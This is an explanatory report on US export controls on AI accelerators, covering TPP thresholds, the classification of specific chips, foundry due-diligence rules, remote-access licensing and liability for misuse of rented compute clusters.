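# Computing power as a regulated resource: export controls on AI chips and liability for misuse of large clusters

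## How the law treats computing power: as a good, a service and a measure of risk

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of machines to do arithmetic. Developers of large AI models need enormous amounts of it to train their models and run them for users. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that supply this power. It later extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere and, in November 2026, to foreign data centers that rent capacity to such companies. Other governments have their own rules. Few courts have had to decide what the owner of a large computing cluster owes to people whom a customer harms with it.

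The law has no general category called "compute". A chip is a good, which customs officers can stop at a border. Capacity rented over a network is a service, and only data crosses the border. Lawmakers use the amount of computation that went into a model as a rough sign of how risky the model may be, and they attach duties to that amount. The same hardware can fall under all three descriptions, with a different person responsible under each.

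### Chips, clusters and who holds them

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Analysts usually measure accelerators against Nvidia's H100, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. A cluster is many accelerators networked so that they can work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice, operators keep the chips close together because communication over distance wastes capacity.

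Very few firms make these chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that products from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Further up the supply chain there are fewer still. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the family of chips to which the H100 belongs. (That share rests on reports from 2021 and 2023, and it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.)

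Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, most of it rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some firms both use compute and rent it out. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies probably keep most of the chips they own inside China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but they can also rent capacity offshore.

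A rule about who may own a chip leaves out much of the industry, including some of the developers that regulators care about most.

### Why lawmakers reach for the hardware

Governments could instead try to control data, algorithms or finished models, but these are files that people can copy at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues based the standard case for controlling compute on the contrast between such files and hardware, though they credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as one of the first to describe it. They argue that hardware is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with a very large power supply. It is also excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. Chips are easy to count and have measurable specifications. Finally, a handful of companies control key steps of production, so a government that can reach those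 companies can reach nearly everyone downstream.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 clusters, projects that if past growth continues, the leading cluster in 2030 could cost more than $200 billion, hold over 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts. A cluster that large would be hard to hide. But the paper also projects that developers will split training across several sites, because 9 gigawatts is hard to find in one place.

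Sastry and colleagues defend regulating computing power against the objection that law usually regulates harmful use and leaves the inputs alone. They argue that a trained model can run on fairly little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and that thieves or hostile states would ignore rules on use anyway. Some models, they add, might also do damage out of proportion to the scale of their use. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons. They also list weaknesses in their proposal: better algorithms get more out of the same chips, a narrow model may be dangerous even if it uses little compute, and controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. They would exempt small-scale computing.

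Excludability seems to be the weakest of the four properties. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, but the owner of a chip in one country can give a customer in another remote access to it within minutes, so the customer can use the chip without possessing it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, had been restricting AI chips for sixteen months when the paper by Sastry and colleagues appeared, so US controls did not grow out of it. The agency's stated reasons are military. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November 2026 rule on rented capacity, cites the dangers of better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation in the hands of rival states. Sastry and colleagues also worry about reckless developers at home, and a threshold that suits the military purpose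 may not suit the purpose of restraining those developers.

### One firm and 1,000 chips

Take a company with its headquarters in Shenzhen that wants the use of 1,000 H100s.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen buys H100 chips. The H100 is a dual-use item, one with both civilian and military applications, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President power over exports of such items. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations include the Commerce Control List, in which advanced AI chips have the export control classification number (ECCN) 3A090 and computers containing them have 4A090. Whether a seller of a listed item needs a license from BIS depends on the reason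 for the control and on the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so a seller to Shenzhen needs one. BIS may then apply a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice, or it may weigh the application case by case.

BIS also restricts exports to foreign companies and people on its Entity List, whose activities it considers an actual or potential threat to US security or foreign policy. If the Shenzhen firm were on the list, the seller would need a license for that reason too.

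These controls still apply after the chips leave the United States. If a Japanese distributor sends them on to China, that is a reexport. If it passes them to another company in Japan, or someone there puts them to a new use, that is an in-country transfer. Either may need a US license, even when nobody involved is American. Because chips are goods, the government can also tax them at the border. Since January 2026, certain advanced chips have carried a 25% import tariff, with exemptions for most domestic uses.

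Now suppose the firm stays in Shenzhen and rents the same 1,000 chips in a data center in Japan, so that no chip goes to China. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) still listed third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain open to Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule restricted part of this access. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US legal measure of a chip's power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 according to Nvidia's published specifications, so 1,000 of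 them total about 15.8 million and exceed the threshold. A firm that rented 750 would stay just under it, provided the data center had no other such customers.

BIS still regulates the chip here. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer the hardware when it will be used for the rental service, a technique called an end-use control. If the Japanese data center already has its chips and takes on the Shenzhen firm as a new customer above the limit, that change of use requires a license, and the data center or another party making the transfer has to apply for it.

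Finally, the firm might train a model. Some laws measure training only by its total number of operations. In January 2025, for example, BIS wrote a rule that put a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on the control list if the developer had not published them and the training had taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced that rule and removed the entry in November 2026, but the EU's AI Act also uses a figure for training compute. These figures are totals, while TPP is a speed. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs a license on its first day, both as a good and as a rented service. Running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, it would perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and take roughly eight years to reach 10^26, the threshold set for dangerous models.

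Sastry and colleagues note that the two measures can work together, because a regulator who knows a cluster's specifications can tell whether it could train a model above a given size. They also warn that there was no fully standardized way to count training compute when they wrote.

Who bears the legal duty depends on how the law treats computing power. The seller or shipper is responsible for an exported chip, and the data center operator may be responsible for a rented one. When the law sets a threshold for the computing power used in training, the model's developer is usually responsible.

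### Fault, strict liability and helping someone else

Licensing happens in advance, whereas liability is decided after a harm. Suppose a customer rents the 1,000 chips and uses them to break into a hospital's network. The customer is liable but may be abroad, anonymous or unable to pay, so the hospital seeks damages from the compute provider.

To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the loss by that failure. A provider that ignored plain signs of an attack would have a weaker defence than one that had no warning.

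Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it was careful. Courts and legislatures reserve this rule for a limited set of cases, such as blasting with explosives and the sale of defective products. In the United States, the product rules generally do not cover services, so it also matters here whether a court treats a cluster as a product or a service.

Secondary liability is liability for helping or enabling a wrong that someone else commits. A provider can be liable in this way only if its customer did something unlawful. Usually the claimant must also show that the provider knew enough about the wrong and contributed enough to it, and much of the argument is over what counts as enough.

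BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment even if the exporter misread the control list in good faith. End-use controls are less strict because they depend on "knowledge", which under the EAR means actual knowledge of a prohibited use or awareness that one is highly probable. This standard does not cover every misuse an exporter might have guessed at, and the Congressional Research Service observes that it limits firms' liability for what buyers do with their products.

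### The US rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has rewritten the chip controls again and again, often to catch products or arrangements that companies had fitted around the previous version.

- **October 2022:** BIS puts advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, on the control list and restricts their sale to China.
- **January 2023:** BIS adds Macau.
- **November 2023:** The revision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) takes effect and catches the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China.
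- **October 2024:** BIS opens its program for pre-approved recipients to data centers worldwide.
- **December 2024:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of most accelerators.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforces.
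- **16 January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) publishes due diligence procedures for chip foundries and packaging companies.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **15 January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.
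- **19 November 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect, adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November 2026 text uses "advanced SI semiconductors" where earlier rules use "AI". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", a term that Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use in official documents. The order did not widen the law, because it borrows the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and leaves earlier regulations as they were, as Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. An "SI chip" in a federal rule is therefore an ordinary AI accelerator. In early December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

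## How a chip is measured and classified

To tell whether a chip needs a license, a seller must first classify it on the Commerce Control List. For an accelerator, this mostly means doing arithmetic with figures from the data sheet. The thresholds are public and exact, so a designer can aim just below them, as Nvidia has done with at least four products.

### What the entries cover

Entry 3A090 has three paragraphs. Paragraphs a and b cover processors, with the more powerful ones in a. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks next to the processor. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain a chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a or 3A090.b, so a server containing an H100 is also controlled.

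Some products already belong to another entry. For example, a server that encrypts data may fall under 5A002 or 5A992, which cover information security. The October 2022 rule covered such products with a general phrase about any other listed item that met the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that phrase with new ".z" paragraphs in nine entries. A 5A002.z server is an encryption product with an advanced AI chip in it, and the seller must comply with both the chip controls and the encryption controls.

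Paragraphs a and b use two measures. One is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The 2 in the formula follows the data-sheet convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so a seller who starts from the advertised figure should not double it again. Nvidia also advertises a higher "sparse" speed, which chips reach by skipping zeros, but the control list uses the "dense" speed. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

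The other measure relates TPP to the amount of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip may contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
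| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

These thresholds date from October 2023. Morrison Foerster lists four groups of changes in the November 2026 rule, and new thresholds are not among them.

If a chip's maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers, paragraph b does not apply to it, and paragraph a applies only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it falls under paragraph a. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, for Chinese gamers.

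### Four chips worked through

The version of the H100 for large servers performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, it performs half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long, so the product is the same. A designer therefore gains nothing by quoting speed at one precision instead of another, provided the chip speeds up in proportion as the numbers get shorter.

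The table applies the same calculation to three other chips, using the manufacturers' published figures.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Paragraph | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3A090.a | 3.3 times the 4,800 line |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | none | 1.3% under the 2,400 line |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 3A090.a | 4.4 times the 4,800 line |
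| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 3A090.a | 7.5 times the 4,800 line |

The H100, MI325X and B200 are so far above 4,800 TPP that their performance density doesn't affect their classification. The MI325X is 0.4% under 21,000 TPP, the threshold below which BIS will consider sales to China case by case.

The H20's classification depends on its density. Nvidia makes the chip from the same die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with many of the processing units disabled. The disabled silicon still counts as area, so the density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in paragraph b. If Nvidia had put the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have been controlled.

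The practical TPP ceiling for data-center chips outside 3A090 is just under 2,400, and the H20 nearly reaches it. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more stays outside the entry only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. The lithography machines that print advanced chips cannot expose more than about 858 square millimetres at once, so a single die cannot be that large. A designer could join several dies in one package, but would pay for a lot of silicon and get little performance from it.

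### From chip-to-chip bandwidth to density

The first version of the entry, in October 2022, had a processing threshold of 4,800, calculated much like TPP. To be covered, a chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS evidently set these thresholds with reference to Nvidia's A100, which scores 4,992 and can exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

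The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by reducing either figure. Nvidia reduced link speed, which its customers would miss less. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second and the same speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Slower links are a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can work around some of the problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with custom software to manage the traffic between them.

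In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip in paragraph a. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS also added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller chips, each below the TPP threshold, to match the power of the restricted ones. The A100's density is about 6.0, which is again just over the threshold.

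Several companies complained that the original entry was hard to apply. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts in both the regulations and semiconductors could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations after what it described as extensive work with its technical advisory committees.

### Why memory came in later

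TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but when a chatbot answers a question, the chip is often waiting for data from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. To produce the next fragment of a word for a single user, the chip has to read almost all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it could do this about 48 times a second. An H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and could do this about 57 times a second.

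The advantage shrinks when the operator serves many users at once, because the chip can use each memory read for all of them, and calculation speed becomes the limit again. Calculation speed also usually matters more in training. But running models is now a large part of accelerators' work, and a measure that rates the H20 at a seventh of an H100 is very inaccurate for some of it.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 3A090.c, which controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. A Chinese company designing its own accelerators needs this memory as much as Nvidia does. The control applies above a "memory bandwidth density" of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack or package. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 per square millimetre, so current products are well above the threshold.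 Paragraph c does not cover HBM that already shares a package with a processor, and the seller classifies that chip using the processor's own figures.

That did not affect the H20. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain a license before sending China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Such a notice binds only the company that receives it, and the thresholds in the control list did not change.

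The January 2026 rule added a limit on a processor's memory speed. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip bound for China must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury explains the second term as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its memory. Nvidia's H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 and the MI325X about 6,000, while the B200 has about 8,000 and also exceeds the TPP limit. BIS avoided its 2022 mistake by disqualifying chips that exceed either limit.

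An independent US laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to confirm the two figures that have limits, as well as the interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, which have none. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch, presumably so that BIS can spot a product altered for the Chinese market.

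### When the manufacturer cannot see the performance

Nvidia knows the TPP of a chip it designed, but a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, may not. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and even if it may analyse the file, it may struggle to work out how fast the finished chip will be. A shell company could therefore order a controlled accelerator and describe it as something harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) says this danger "is not hypothetical" and points to persistent attempts at evasion through intermediaries.

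Since the end of January 2025, a foundry or packaging company exporting a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer made it for data centers, which rules out the exception for gaming cards. Unless the company can rebut this presumption, it has to follow every requirement for a 3A090.a chip. The presumption covers many ordinary products, such as phone processors, because they come from the same production lines.

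One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, whose own statements about TPP and density a foundry may accept. Authorized designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or a Group A:1 or A:5 country, mostly US allies, and must have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their orders, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry completes a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

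Authorized status was meant to be a temporary step toward approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned that from 13 April 2026 only companies that had applied for approved status could hold authorized status, and for no more than 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. Designers that have relied on authorized status have less than a month left to apply for approved status.

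The remaining ways depend on counting transistors. If a foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion. If another company does the packaging, that company can make the attestation, provided it is one of 24 on an approved list. For chips without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. (BIS's explanation of the rule skips 2028.)

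The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit, while a package with two such dies counts as 50 billion, which is over it. Real designs rarely fill every available space, so the method tends to overstate the number. The count has little direct connection to TPP, but a foundry can check it. BIS considers a chip under the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip; the A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion.

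In November 2026 BIS withdrew the transistor-counting routes from many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, reports that a foundry or packager can no longer use them if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of five countries, including Singapore, that the same rule made subject to chip licensing. These designers now need approved or authorized status. None of the five countries is in Group A:1 or A:5, so a company headquartered in Singapore cannot be authorized and must get onto the approved list.

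The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the change as a way to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 describes the scheme the change is meant to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into parts that each stay under the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Counting the transistors in each part does not reveal this if the buyer joins the parts afterwards.

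The remedy is blunt, because a Singaporean start-up with a 5-billion-transistor camera chip now faces the same presumption as one with a disguised accelerator, however certain the packager is of the count. According to 이, smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the old routes, and six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, including Samsung. Designers in the five countries can apply to BIS for approval, and a company that is refused remains eligible for individual licenses. How much harm the change does will depend largely on how quickly BIS handles the applications, and it has already had to extend one deadline partly because of the time this takes.

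### What the numbers leave out

TPP is a theoretical peak, so two chips with the same score can differ widely in useful work, depending on their memory, the links between chips and the software that divides up the job. A poorly balanced chip with a high score needs a license, while a well-balanced one just under the threshold does not. Since 2023, the thresholds in paragraphs a and b have also excluded networking. BIS could have kept the old bandwidth figure as a separate trigger but chose not to. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the H800's.

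A limit on each chip does not limit the total computing power of a cluster. About 6,700 H20s have the combined TPP of 1,000 H100s. The density thresholds help prevent such substitution only for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. A data-center chip below that level is outside paragraphs a and b, whatever its density. The usual reply is that a buyer who makes up the difference with more chips needs more electricity and networking equipment and has more breakdowns. This argument is stronger for training, where all the chips must work together, than for serving a chatbot, where small groups of chips can answer different users independently.

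Better algorithms are a harder problem because no specification on a data sheet captures them, and Sastry and colleagues count them among the weaknesses of controlling compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown responded in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that whoever has the most computing power can use the same improvement to go further, and will usually reach a new capability first. This seems right about relative position, but it is less reassuring if the worry is a fixed capability, such as designing a particular weapon, because a country with weaker chips reaches that point eventually and may not care who was first.

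The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also adjust the figures. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) cited press reports that the October 2023 rules were expected to be updated at least once a year. Some corrections have come faster. In December 2024 BIS defined advanced memory chips partly by the size of a memory cell, using a figure from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later it raised the limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres after finding that the chips being manufactured did not match the roadmap's theoretical model.

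The best argument for TPP is probably practical, since an exporter can calculate it from published figures and a laboratory can check it. Neither can do this for "usefulness for AI". TPP works well as a rough guide to training power, but it needs to be combined with a memory figure to assess a chip for running models. So far BIS has included a memory figure only in its policy on sales to China, and has left paragraphs a and b as they were when Nvidia designed the H20.

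## When a US license is needed: reach, destination, ownership and use

A seller who has classified an accelerator under 3A090, or a server under 4A090, still has to work out whether a particular sale needs a license. The seller first checks whether US law reaches the item. If it does, any one of three things can trigger a license requirement: the country the item is going to, the company that owns the buyer, or the use the buyer plans for it. For example, a sale to an office in Tokyo can need a license because the office belongs to a company in Beijing.

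### Whether US law reaches the item

The EAR apply to goods inside the United States and to goods of US origin anywhere, so a US-made accelerator stays under US law even after it is resold abroad. They also apply to some foreign-made products with US parts. The "de minimis" rule exempts such a product if controlled US parts are at most 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to a country such as Iran or North Korea. A part counts as controlled if sending it to the same destination by itself would require a license.

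A $100,000 medical scanner that a German company builds with a $20,000 US accelerator is therefore under the 25% limit. An AI server probably isn't, because accelerators account for most of its price. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 control on rented capacity has no de minimis exemption.

Most accelerators, though, come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which puts a foreign-made item under US law because of the US technology used to make it. The version for advanced computing, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, covers items that fall under 3A090, 4A090 or a related .z paragraph. The item must also either be the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as chip-design tools, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. TSMC uses US machines to etch, coat and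 inspect its wafers, so the rule covers its AI chips even if a British company designed them.

BIS wrote this version in October 2022 for goods bound for China, widened it a year later and made it worldwide in January 2025. The worldwide scope is still in force, according to Morrison Foerster. US jurisdiction now covers many more shipments than need a license. A Taiwanese-made H100 shipped to a German university is subject to the EAR but normally needs no license. If the university later sends it to Shenzhen, that reexport requires a license.

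### Where it is going

In November 2023, BIS began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries of concern for national security or missile technology and countries under arms embargoes. The rule applied to 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026). It did not cover Malaysia or Singapore.

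In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which replaced this list with a worldwide license requirement. Buyers in 18 close partners of the United States, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could still get chips almost freely. China and the other D:5 countries remained largely unable to buy them. BIS gave each remaining country, including Poland and India, a quota of 790 million TPP of licensed chips, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the quota.

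A company could also get its own allocation by becoming a "validated end user", a buyer the US government has vetted in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for an approved company would no longer count against the host country's quota. Companies from the partner countries could seek approval to build almost anywhere, and other companies could seek it country by country.

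The rule also required licenses for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Because a developer abroad could train such a model on US-controlled chips, BIS wrote a second foreign direct product rule to cover weights produced that way.

The argument for requiring licenses everywhere is that smugglers then have no unregulated country to work from. The drawback was that BIS put many friendly governments under quotas. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

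BIS then took eighteen months to repeal the Diffusion Rule, which it had already said it would not enforce. It sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered whether a press release could suspend a regulation. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. BIS had argued that it was only describing its enforcement discretion at the start of a longer process. GAO agreed that the repeal was not yet final, but found that the order telling staff not to enforce the rule was. GAO wrote that in the meantime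 the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". GAO cannot make BIS enforce the rule, so the decision changed little in practice, but it matters to the dispute over Chinese subsidiaries described below.

The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the worldwide requirement, the quotas and the control on model weights. It kept two provisions, the worldwide reach of § 734.9(h) and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies move controlled chips between certain countries for design, production and storage without a license for each shipment.

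The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored the license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone else. The requirement also covers transfers within each country. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions or a downgrade in the country groups. Certain shipments already on their way on 19 November have 30 days to arrive without a license.

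Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement in the five countries, provided that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports the transaction. Reports are monthly under § 743.10 of the EAR, and the first cycle began on 1 December, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a French or Malaysian competitor needs one.

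Gayed welcomes this as an advantage for US cloud companies in fast-growing markets. It is less convincing as a safeguard against diversion. American authorities can hold the US parent responsible, and BIS can see from the monthly reports where the chips went, but neither US ownership nor reporting stops the data center from renting the chips to a Chinese customer. BIS left such rentals to its separate control on remote access.

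BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data-center operators apply for advance approval in countries where advanced chips required a license, except those in D:5. Suppliers could then ship to approved operators without getting a license each time. An approved operator could move equipment between its own authorized sites but could not transfer it to another company in the country. The Diffusion Rule then split the program into the worldwide and country-by-country versions.

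That route appears to be closed. Gayed reports that the November rule removed the data-center framework from § 748.15 of the EAR, and Morrison Foerster does not list it among the parts that survived. This is uncertain because Gayed says elsewhere that BIS removed only the program's caps, and BIS mentions in its own summary rescinding the Diffusion Rule's changes, which would leave the original 2024 program in place. Until BIS clarifies this, an operator in Malaysia or the Gulf can rely only on an individual license.

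### Who owns the buyer

Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if the company or its "ultimate parent company" is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this test, a Chinese company could have opened an office in Kuala Lumpur and ordered chips from there.

BIS has never defined "ultimate parent". A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Malaysian one may have one ultimate parent, two or none. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that lawyers raised this problem in 2023 and that BIS has since made the term even less clear by using the plural, "ultimate parent companies". A company with Chinese founders and investors but a real headquarters in Singapore may fall outside the test.

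BIS first placed the test in § 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the more powerful chips, those in 3A090.a and 4A090.a, into § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which raised the question of whether it had also stopped enforcing the ban on unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

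An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened", argued that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Two days later, BIS replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the promise had never covered these sales, because the license requirement for them was older than the Diffusion Rule. An official told Hawkins that anyone who had shipped to such a buyer without a license, even before the guidance, had broken the law.

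Some Trump officials and export lawyers disagreed, arguing that the May 2025 decisions had made such sales legal until BIS published its guidance. BIS had said nothing in 2025 about Chinese-owned buyers in countries outside the 2023 list, and a company reading the announcement could reasonably have taken "will not enforce" to cover the whole worldwide requirement. The memo also claimed, without giving evidence, that BIS had confirmed this reading to one company in a written advisory opinion. The BIS official called the claim false but said the agency was still checking its records for other written communications.

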